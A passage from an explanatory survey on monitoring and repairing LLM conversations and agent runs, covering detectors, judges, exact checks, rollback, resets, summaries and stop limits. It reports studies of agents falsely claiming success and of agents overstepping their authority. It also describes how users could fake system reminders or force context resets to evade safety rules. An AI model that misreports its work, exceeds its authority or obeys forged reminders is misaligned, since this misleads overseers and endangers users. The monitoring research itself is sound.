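The *detection delay* is the time between the start of the trouble and the alarm, which is three turns in this example. If the scores average m after the trouble starts, the sum grows by about m − k per turn, and the alarm takes roughly h / (m − k) turns. With the settings above, an average of 1.2 takes about four turns and an average of 0.6 takes 25. At an average of 0.4, the sum keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. A common choice for k is half the shift in average score that the developer wants to detect.

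### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, calls this the classic trade-off in detecting change, and adds that the turns of a conversation depend on one another. Textbook formulas for h often assume that observations are independent.

Developers can avoid those formulas by measuring whole healthy conversations. Suppose a developer has 200 of them that the monitor has not seen during training, and will accept false alarms in 5%:

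1. Run the monitor on each conversation and record the highest value that S reaches.
2. Sort the 200 highest values.
3. Set h so that only ten of them exceed it.

The resulting false-alarm rate is per conversation, not per message, so the healthy conversations should be about as long as those the monitor will be used on.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds in a similar way, using successful agent runs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%. It meets this target on average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can produce somewhat more false alarms than planned.

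### A monitor trained only on healthy runs

Dubey built a monitor for agents on these principles and tested it on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. Dubey states in one place that 770 of the runs used live agents with real tools, and in another that all of them did. The agents were mostly small models that are now old: Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor works as follows:

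1. After each step, software records 43 numbers in three channels. The text of the step supplies 32 of them, the surprisingness of its tokens supplies four, and the action supplies seven, such as the type of tool, the time taken and whether there was an error.
2. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. It has learned only from healthy runs, so a large prediction error suggests that the run has stopped behaving like a healthy one.
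3. A separate CUSUM adds up the errors in each channel.
4. The channel with the highest sum determines whether there is an alarm.

Basing the decision on the channel with the strongest signal keeps the other channels from diluting it. If the four token numbers each rose by 3 and nothing else changed, the average over all 43 numbers would rise by only 0.28. In simulated tests, using separate channels this way contributed more to the monitor's advantage than the type of network did.

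Dubey planted failures at known steps in nine sets of real runs. For each failure, the table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the sets that contained it.

| Failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A series of failing tools | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

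Loops and failing tools change what an agent does, but corrupted content may leave its behaviour unchanged. An agent given the wrong document can summarise it as smoothly as the right one. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, including whether a search result resembles the query. Across ten datasets, these measurements raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% without reducing detection of the other failures.

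The paper also reports that the monitor detected 71% of failures, with false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. Those figures come from simulated data, in which a program wrote the 43 numbers directly, without a language model. Dubey designed each simulated failure to leave a trace in particular channels. The test shows that the monitor can find such traces, but it doesn't measure how often real failures leave them.

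Accumulating evidence helps more when the run continues for longer after the failure begins. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a simpler one that examines each step separately. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

On an outside collection of 1,882 agent runs, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745, so it ranked failing runs above healthy ones fairly well. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures. Of the failing runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive mistake.

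### When the baseline no longer fits

A monitor that learns what is normal for one model may be useless on another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUROC fell to 0.527, which is close to guessing, and 75% of healthy runs set off an alarm. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the failures on Llama were quite detectable.

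The monitor also did badly on natural failures. In 30 high-temperature runs with no planted failures, it caught one of three fabrications. When Dubey built a new baseline from runs at that temperature, 36% of healthy runs still set off an alarm.

Every monitor that measured surprise step by step missed slow drift, because each small step stayed close to the prediction. CUSUM can add up small deviations only if they show up in the score.

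Dropping the token-surprise channel, by contrast, cost nothing: the AUROC changed by 0.000 on the four sets of runs where Dubey tried it.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a more general version of the problem with slow drift. They simulated five agents that exchanged information about a changing world. When they based the limits of normal behaviour on a fixed early period, the monitor repeatedly flagged ordinary learning. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided those false alarms. But when one agent gradually began giving the others a useless stock phrase over 800 steps, these limits moved along with the damage. The same change over ten steps set off clear alarms.

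They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. In a conversation, a developer can at least choose a different baseline for each signal. The subject and tone may reasonably change, so a recent baseline suits them, but a peanut allergy or a policy against encouraging delusions needs a fixed baseline.

Monitors can also look for changes across a product's whole traffic, for example after a model update. Xie recommends suspending the old calibration when such a change appears and rebuilding it from new data. No single detector suits every change. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) compared methods for detecting shifts in users' inputs. A method based on the shape of the cloud of embeddings did best when the shape changed but the average did not (an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.782). Simpler statistics did better when the mix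 of subtopics changed, and every method was mediocre at detecting a change of style.

### Classifiers and judges

Dubey's monitor needs no examples of failure. A *classifier monitor*, such as TRACER, needs past conversations with known outcomes to learn from. A judge needs only written instructions for assessing the conversation.

Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on agent runs from 39 models. It assigns each step to one of a few learned event types, then uses the sequence to estimate how likely the run is to fail within a chosen number of steps. On four benchmarks, at thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures. The researchers have not tested it on unseen tasks or agents.

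Their comparison also shows why a detection rate should be reported with the detection delay. Two older methods caught at least 81% of failures on three of the benchmarks, but mostly just before the run ended, too late to save much. Training the new monitor to predict failures further ahead produced earlier warnings, but on some benchmarks it also reduced the share of failures caught, because a step long before a failure often looks normal.

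The types of monitor differ greatly in speed and price. Baidya and colleagues measured 34–112 milliseconds per check for their small classifier, and roughly three to four seconds and one to three US cents per check for GPT-5.2 as a judge. Having GPT-5.2 judge every turn of a 30-turn conversation would therefore cost 30 to 90 cents.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a judge rereads the whole conversation at each check, the compute it needs grows faster than the conversation. In a conversation of 100 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while a judge that rereads everything after every message processes about a million. Checking only every fifth message would cut the judge's total by about four-fifths, but could delay an alarm by up to four messages.

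| | Trained on healthy runs | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Healthy runs from the same set-up | Past successes and failures | Good instructions |
| Time per check | Under 1 millisecond (Dubey) | 34–112 milliseconds (Baidya and colleagues) | 3–4 seconds (Baidya and colleagues) |
| Likely to miss | Slow drift, plausible but wrong content | Failures unlike those in its training data | Errors behind a confident reply, early errors in long runs |

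### What judges overlook

The faults a judge catches depend heavily on what it is shown and what the developer asks it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this at a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by planting a single fault in each copy of a correct run. One fault was issuing a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

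Faults in four categories left the final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the customer's request and that reply could not detect them. Under those conditions, Qwen2.5 14B still flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs in these categories. It flagged the correct runs they were copied from just as often, and it flagged 33% of all correct runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags.

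The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It caught all 200 faults in those four categories and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But it rarely compared the reply with the facts. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run.

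Confident wording can mislead larger judges too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied cases where a customer-service agent reported success but the database showed it had failed. The 9,876 runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to tell these false successes from real ones. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept statements such as "your refund has been processed".

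A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. But it had learned the vocabulary of its domain, so when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.67–0.70. Adding 50–100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC of a version of it to 0.79–0.83.

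Advani also reports that flagging 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures exaggerate the classifier's advantage. Reported precision was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, which implies that false successes made up a much larger share of the judge's test set. Flagging 10% of that set could have caught at most about 22% of its false successes.

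### Stronger judges and stronger agents

Dubey's agents and most of Advani's judges are well behind current models, but newer judges also miss many failures. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges finished code changes from 35 agent configurations and compared their verdicts with the code's test results. The table gives the median across the configurations.

| Judge | Failed changes it accepted | Correct changes it rejected |
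|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |

Used as a monitor, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 60% of the failures and raise a false alarm on 22% of the successes. The judges saw only the problem description and the proposed change, and could not run anything. A judge with access to test results or the agent's steps might do better.

Failures by stronger agents were harder to catch. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A judge can therefore become less reliable when a developer upgrades the agent, even if the judge stays the same. Li also corrected the judges' scores for a new agent using error rates measured on its predecessor. The average error in comparing the two versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points,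 so calibration transferred as badly for judges as it did for Dubey's monitor.

Judges do better on narrow questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether agents operating a computer had noticed an error made earlier in the task. It agreed with people on 89% of 36 runs by GPT-5.5 and 92% of 49 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. When given a list of specific criteria for each task, it agreed on 93% and 89% of the individual items, respectively. The judge assessed completed work, so these results do not show how early it would have noticed a problem.

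Judges are less accurate on longer runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy on individual steps was 4–13 percentage points lower, and their accuracy in finding the first error was 11–22 points lower. The drop was generally smaller for the strongest models. Finding the first error matters most for a monitor that is supposed to act before the damage spreads.

Forecasting failure is harder still. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without giving it any training examples, whether a run would fail within the next three steps. It did no better than a simple statistical method and much worse than their classifier. A judge may recognise an error without being able to predict how soon it will make the run fail, something a classifier learns from the outcomes of past runs.

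Training a language model for the task can combine some advantages of both approaches. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that checks a run for the decisive error after every step. The model scored 66.4 on the project's own benchmark, about 20 points above the best proprietary model. This method still requires calling a language model after every step, though a much smaller one.

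### Passing doubtful cases to a judge

Instead of choosing one monitor, a developer can run a cheap one all the time and call a judge only when the cheap one is unsure or suspicious. This is *escalation*. If every check costs c for the cheap monitor and J for the judge, and a share α of steps goes to the judge, the average cost per step is:

cost = c + α · J

*StepShield* (2026) tested this arrangement on agents that overstep their authority. A rule-based filter gave each step a confidence score. The filter decided steps that scored at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and only those in between went to a judge. These made up 25.8% of all steps, so the cost of running the judge fell by about three-quarters. The share of escalated steps barely changed when the share of misbehaving agents varied from 1% to 20%. The saving is worthwhile only if the filter's confident decisions are usually right, because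 the judge never checks the steps the filter has cleared.

Escalation also depends on the judge's accuracy. Dubey first simulated it with an assumed judge that caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms in 2% of healthy cases. Calling this judge only when the lightweight monitor flagged a possible failure preserved 82% of the detections it would have made by checking every step, with 8% of the calls. Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts taken from labelled runs. It caught 54.8% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. When the simulation used those rates, the number of calls stayed low but only 43% of the detections remained.

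The judge and the lightweight monitor missed different kinds of failure. On the same set of real runs, the judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case of corrupted context. The wrong goal was obvious from the text, but the corruption was easier to see in the measurements.

The way a developer combines the two is therefore important. Suppose a low-compute monitor catches 60% of failures with 10% false alarms, a judge catches 55% with 5%, and their errors are independent.

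| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 33% | 0.5% |
| Either is enough | 82% | 14.5% |

If the monitor and the judge tend to catch different failures, as in Dubey's runs, requiring both to agree catches fewer than 33% of failures, while accepting an alarm from either catches more than 82%. Requiring the judge to confirm each alarm before escalation therefore works poorly for failures the judge cannot detect. A developer could escalate corrupted tool results on the monitor's alarm alone, and use the judge to check a sample of apparently normal turns for drift.

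### Checks with exact answers

Some failures require no estimate of risk. A *deterministic check* is an ordinary program that tests whether a definite condition holds, and it always gives the same answer for the same conversation. It has no baseline to learn and no threshold to set. Dubey wrote several for the agents in the study:

- recalculate a total that the agent has stated from the tool results it received
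- confirm that the agent made every tool call the task requires
- check that a tool's result has one of the forms that the tool can return
- check that the last step contains an actual answer

On the same runs, the recalculation alone caught 60% of failures, and adding the check for required calls increased that to 96%. The monitor caught 54%. The checks raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor raised 11.

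Dubey had written these checks after looking at failures in those runs, so they needed testing on new ones. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They also caught all 110 failures by Llama 3.1 8B without any adjustment, whereas the monitor had failed when moved between models. Even with no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, the true rate could still be about 2%.

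The check on the form of tool results raised no alarm on 1,825 healthy runs. It caught only 46% of cases of corrupted context, but it nearly always caught those within one step. A statistical monitor that has to accumulate evidence can rarely be as quick.

These results depend on tasks that have exact answers. A program can add up prices, but it cannot check whether a reply to a bereaved user is kind. It also cannot detect a wrong price that a tool returned in the correct format, unless it has another source for comparison. For the father's dinners, a program could search every ingredient list for peanuts, but the search would need to include other names, such as groundnuts, and ignore the phrase "peanut-free".

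An exact rule can still be too strict. Mohammadi wrote one that required the support agent's tool calls to follow a set sequence. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent had used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. With a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed every other rule.

Such an alarm can be correct even when the outcome is good. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a retail agent, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Of 265 runs scored as successful on the benchmark, 21 broke at least one rule. A developer who judged alarms only by the final outcome would count an alarm on any of those 21 runs as false, even though the agent had violated the shop's policy.

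## Automatic recovery: reminders, rollback and context resets

After an alarm, software can try to repair the conversation before stopping it or involving a person. *Recovery* means returning the conversation to a state from which it can still achieve its purpose. Removing only the symptom is easier. If the supermarket's software banned the words "lentil curry", the assistant might suggest chickpea curry three times instead. A detector of repeated text might then raise fewer alarms, but the father would still have no dinner for Thursday. Tests of a remedy therefore have to measure whether the task succeeds afterwards.

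### Five remedies

The table lists the main remedies in order of how much history they discard. The last two are *context resets*.

| Remedy | What the model reads next | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling | The same conversation | Some loops | Wrong facts, drift |
| Reminder | The same conversation and an added instruction | A rule that the model has stopped following, some drift | A fact that is missing from both the history and the reminder |
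| Rollback | The conversation up to an earlier point | Faults that began after that point | Faults that began before it |
| Summary | A short account of the conversation | Repetition and errors that the summary leaves out | Errors that the summary repeats |
| Empty context | The system prompt and the next message | Any fault that comes from the history | The loss of everything the user has said |

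*Changed sampling* affects only how the model chooses its next tokens. Raising the temperature prevented some loops in command-line agents, though most persisted. Lowering it makes a model more predictable but does little to help once the model has lost track of a task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on the same task. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the whole task at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the task arrived in pieces. Even at temperature 0, the output varies slightly, and one different word in an early reply can change everything after it.

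A *reminder* can bring a neglected instruction back to the end of the context, but it can't supply a fact it doesn't contain. If the software has cut the father's message about peanuts to save space, a reminder to "respect the user's dietary needs" won't help. The reminder would have to mention peanuts, so the software would need its own record of the allergy. That record also has to be current, since models often follow a reminder of a rule the user has changed. Reminders reduced drift in the experiment by Dongre and colleagues, but in some cases the drift resumed in later turns.

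*Rollback* removes the bad replies from what the model reads, but it doesn't undo their effects. An agent that has sent an email or issued a refund can't take it back by deleting the record, and without the record it might do it again. In a chat, the user still remembers the deleted replies. If the software rolled back the chef's insults without telling the father, the assistant would have no record of why he was angry.

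A context reset removes more of the fault but also more of the useful history. None of the five remedies can fix a cause outside the conversation, such as a stock database that returns the same error to every request.

### Rollback with a hint

Dubey tested rollback on agent runs that had failed an exact check, such as a recalculation of the agent's stated total. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, so the agent kept its tool results and redid only the later work. Dubey compared several ways of continuing from there on 55 runs with wrong answers, and repeated each three times. A separate grader, whose answers the agent never received, decided whether the new result was correct.

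| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered | p-value against a plain retry | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain retry) | 16% | – | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 0.035 | 5.8 |
| The finding, with the values | 36% | 0.019 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
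| A policy that Dubey calls adaptive | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

The plain retry is an important control because a model can get a different answer by luck. Without it, the whole 45% would have seemed to be the effect of the hint. Dubey made five comparisons with this control, so a standard correction requires a p-value below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only naming the failed check meets that threshold. These results don't establish that naming the check is better than a general instruction. The two differ by about five runs out of 55, and Dubey tested each only against the plain retry.

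Giving the agent the values brought no further improvement. The hint contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs, but only about 20 runs recovered, so the agent sometimes failed even when the hint gave it the correct total. Telling the agent to use the calculator it already had did not clearly help either, although most failures were arithmetic errors.

Across all 120 runs in the test, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It recovered 25 failures and broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs. A statistical monitor with false alarms would also roll back some healthy runs, which might make some of them worse.

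Dubey then planted five kinds of failure in 25 live runs and let the behavioural monitor trigger the repairs. Retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent's goal had drifted. It did not fix loops or series of tool failures, because the broken tools returned the same bad results on the new attempt. The software had to escalate those runs instead.

### Choosing which replies to remove

Dubey's rollback point was easy to choose because the tasks clearly separated gathering facts from using them. Ordinary conversations lack that separation, and the harmful reply may be several turns back.

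Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, looked for the replies that hurt the model's performance in simulated conversations where the user reveals a task bit by bit. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and let the model answer them again. They repeated this for each earlier reply.

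In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result. On average, replacing a reply improved the result for 31.5% of the replies in a conversation, changed nothing for 57.6%, and made the result worse for 10.8%. How far a reply was from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so a program that always deletes the latest reply will often miss the one whose replacement would help.

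Part of the improvement came from giving the model another try. As a control, Li and colleagues replayed the same turns without replacing anything, using 40 conversations with the open model Qwen3-14B. Replacement raised the average score by 0.085 over the control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the control, 35 did worse and the rest made no difference. The method identifies harmful replies only by running the conversation again and scoring the result, so it can't yet be used to choose a rollback point in a live chat.

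A cruder option is to replace all the earlier replies and keep the user's messages. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,924 conversations whose final answers could be marked right or wrong, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a monitor would add. The models solved 69% of the tasks without any replacement, and replacing the history every time raised this to 75%. A perfect monitor that triggered the replacement only in failing conversations would have raised it to 85%. A monitor that caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 14% of successes, as TRACER did on its own data, would have raised it to about 76%, barely better than replacing the history every time. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes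 are unrelated to whether replacing the history would help. Some of the changes in both directions also come from chance variation between runs.

Replacing the earlier replies raised the average score by 0.223 when the model had to write calls to outside software, but lowered it by 0.133 when the model had to write a program. This may be because an earlier draft of a program can contain work worth keeping. Overall, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

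### Starting again with the whole task

Much of the case for restarting comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The paper tested models on tasks revealed in pieces over several turns, and on the same pieces listed in a single message. With the list, the models averaged 95.1% of their score on the original wording, so the pieces still contained nearly everything the models needed.

The researchers advise users to start a new conversation when the old one has gone wrong, preferably after asking the model to consolidate everything they have said so far, and then to paste the result into the new conversation. This advice is an inference from the single-message results. The experiment did not measure how many failed conversations recover this way when the failing model writes the consolidation. The list in the single-message condition was also complete and correct, which a confused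 model's consolidation may not be.

Repeating the task inside the old conversation worked less well. When the simulated user restated all the earlier pieces on every turn, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini recovered 15–20% of the loss, which is about four or five points for a model that falls from 90 to 65. Restating everything in a final message did better, but a real system cannot identify the last message in advance. Warning the model at the start that the user would probably reveal the task over several turns improved performance by only about 1%.

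All of these models are now old. Philippe Laban, one of the study's lead researchers, later retested the effect on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern: revealing the task gradually lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting the model look up documents did not remove the problem with any retrieval method it tested.

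Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart:

1. After each reply, the software calculates the average entropy of the model's token choices.
2. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold since the previous reply, it raises an alarm.
3. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt.
4. A new instance of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
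5. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

The table shows the average scores for GPT-4o. The figures without resets come from the earlier study.

| Task | Whole task at once | Revealed gradually | Revealed gradually, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 82.9 | 61.3 | 76.3 |
| Database queries | 91.7 | 42.3 | 95.7 |
| Calls to outside software | 97.1 | 65.0 | 82.0 |
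| Captions for tables | 32.2 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Arithmetic | 91.9 | 67.9 | 89.3 |

The resets recovered most of the loss on four of the five tasks and slightly over half on the fifth, calls to outside software. The entropy alarm's contribution to this recovery is less certain. Khalid and colleagues compared it with random resets and with a reset every five turns, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On database queries, the alarm gained 40 percentage points and the fixed schedule gained 26, but the alarm triggered 96 resets and the schedule only 44. The comparison is fairer on calls to outside software, where the alarm used the fewest resets and gained 12.5 points, against 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from restarting with a consolidated prompt, and a smaller part from the timing.

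An alarm for rising entropy is also unlikely to detect a confident loop, in which entropy falls. The rewriting step can lose details too. The small Llama model had trouble rewriting prompts that contained whole tables, and its caption score fell from 13.3 to 12.3 with resets.

### Summaries

ERGO discards all of the assistant's replies, which causes problems when the user refers to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* gives the example of a user who asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the assistant's reply, the model can't tell which reference the user means.

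The same study tested a compromise on real conversations: keep every user message word for word, but replace each of the assistant's replies with a one-sentence summary. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote their own summaries, and GPT-5 judged the answers. Answers based on the summaries were often as good as or better than those based on the full history. They were also about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what had come before. Answers given with no history were much worse, although 36.4% of the user messages made sense without it.

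In one of its examples, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. When the old code was in its context, the model copied a setting that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote a correct program without that code. A one-sentence summary saying that the assistant had provided UMAP code would probably have been enough for the later request.

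These were mostly ordinary conversations, and the researchers shortened the history without waiting for a breakdown. Their results show that summaries usually do little harm, but are only indirect evidence about rescuing a conversation that has already failed.

The danger is greater when a failing model summarises the whole conversation, including what the user said. After the cooking assistant has suggested peanut noodles, its summary might state that the family enjoys Asian food and has no dietary restrictions. The summary would replace the father's message about the allergy, which had been in the context alongside the mistake, so the next model would have no evidence that the summary was wrong.

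Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the user's messages or a list of the user's requirements unchanged, as in the one-sentence method. They can also have a different model write the summary, but that model needs access to the original facts because it may repeat errors if it reads the same polluted history. In tasks with exact data, a separate program can calculate the current state, as in Şenol's verified summaries.

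Automatic summarisation is already common in coding tools. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor shorten the context in several ways, including deleting old tool results or moving them to files, summarising early turns when the context window fills up, and letting users clear or compact the history themselves. Because a full window triggers the summarisation whether or not the conversation has gone wrong, it comes too late for a task that went wrong on the fifth turn and can interrupt a healthy session at an awkward point. It works as a recovery mechanism only if a monitor or the user can also trigger it earlier.

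### Reminders in long chats

Anthropic uses reminders in its consumer chatbot, Claude. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists six reminders and warnings that the company may send the model when a classifier flags the user's message or some other condition is met. One of them, the *long-conversation reminder*, is meant to "help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message, and the model is supposed to follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

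Because the reminder arrives inside the user's message, a user could write a fake one. The prompt therefore tells Claude that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens its restrictions, and to be wary of any text in the user's message that would loosen them. The prompt does not specify how long a conversation must be before the reminder appears.

Some users object that the reminder treats healthy conversations as suspicious. According to *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion essay in UX Magazine, people could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, including instructions to stop praising their ideas, look for flaws in their thinking and watch for symptoms of mental illness. Someone who had spent three hours editing a novel could reasonably find this insulting. The essay is one critic's account and does not measure how often this happened.

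The technology site Noqta (2026) reports a related complaint from hundreds of users, who said Claude told them to rest or sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta attributes it partly to the long-conversation reminder, but McAllister did not confirm this in his reply, and the model's training could also be responsible.

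Outsiders can't easily settle the question from the published prompts. Anthropic explains in a later edition of *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt did not mention. The model replied that its instructions for the feature came from additional blocks outside the core prompt. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's explanation.

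If length alone triggers a reminder and one long chat in a hundred has drifted, 99 of every 100 reminders go to healthy conversations, so their wording has to be harmless when nothing is wrong. Restating the user's task or the requested tone is fairly harmless. Telling the model to look for signs of mental illness can do harm, because it may act on that instruction with a user who is well. It would be safer to send such an instruction only when the user's messages provide some evidence of a problem.

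### Warning signs that a reset erases

The main objection to context resets is that they delete evidence of danger along with the text that caused the fault. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts early in a conversation, and the assistant later becomes repetitive. The software resets the context and keeps only a summary of the current topic, which is the user's medication. If the user then asks how much of it is too much, the question looks like an ordinary request for safety information.

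Some of Claude's safety rules depend on this kind of history. Once Claude has refused a request for child safety reasons, the prompt for Opus 4.7 requires extreme caution with every later request in the conversation. If a reset removed the refusal, nothing in the conversation would trigger the rule. A user might try to get around the rule by causing a reset, for example by making the conversation repetitive enough to set off an alarm.

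The software can keep a complete log outside the model's context, where a monitor can still read it, but the model answers without this log unless something adds the relevant part to its context.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them as a general memory of the user. For now, they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when to create a note, how much history to include and how long that history should count.

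OpenAI designed the notes for people who reveal a risk in one conversation and make a related request in another. A context reset also removes the earlier signs from the model's view, so the notes should help there too, though OpenAI has reported results only for separate conversations. In the medication example, the note would record the suicidal thoughts without bringing back the repetitive replies.

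OpenAI tested its changes on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations:

| Test | Improvement in safe responses: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses: harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company does not give the scores before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% safe responses or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk. The results also combine the effects of the notes and of new training that taught ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully. In the single-conversation tests, the training probably accounts for most of the gain, since the notes are meant for information from other conversations.

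Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. This is reassuring about the average user, but it is little evidence about the few who have a mistaken note. If the model wrongly attributed a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who created the character, the error would survive a reset and could make later answers needlessly guarded. The novelist would also have trouble correcting the note without knowing it existed.

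## Stopping the conversation: loop breakers, turn limits and ended chats

Some faults, such as a stock database that returns the same error every time, persist after every attempt at recovery, and each attempt costs money. The software can then *stop*, ending the reply, the agent's run or the whole chat without a finished answer. The user can usually start again, but may have to sort out half-finished work. For example, an agent might stop after adding a licence notice to only 30 of 50 files.

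Some mechanisms stop a run when a detector finds a problem, as a loop breaker does when repetition is detected. Others need no detector because they stop the run at a *fixed limit* on turns, tokens, time or money, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit caps the cost of failures that no detector recognises. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a developer describes an app in which the model sometimes kept calling a tool for hours, in some cases for 37. When the developer ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. On one day the app made 83 requests to the model and the bill exceeded £400, nearly £5 per request, which the developer suspected was due to the loop. If so, a spending cap or a ten-minute limit on each request would have helped, but a cap of 100 requests a day would not.

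Limits also protect against faults in the surrounding program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes repeated requests for a readable plan, which a limit of five attempts would have ended without any analysis of the replies.

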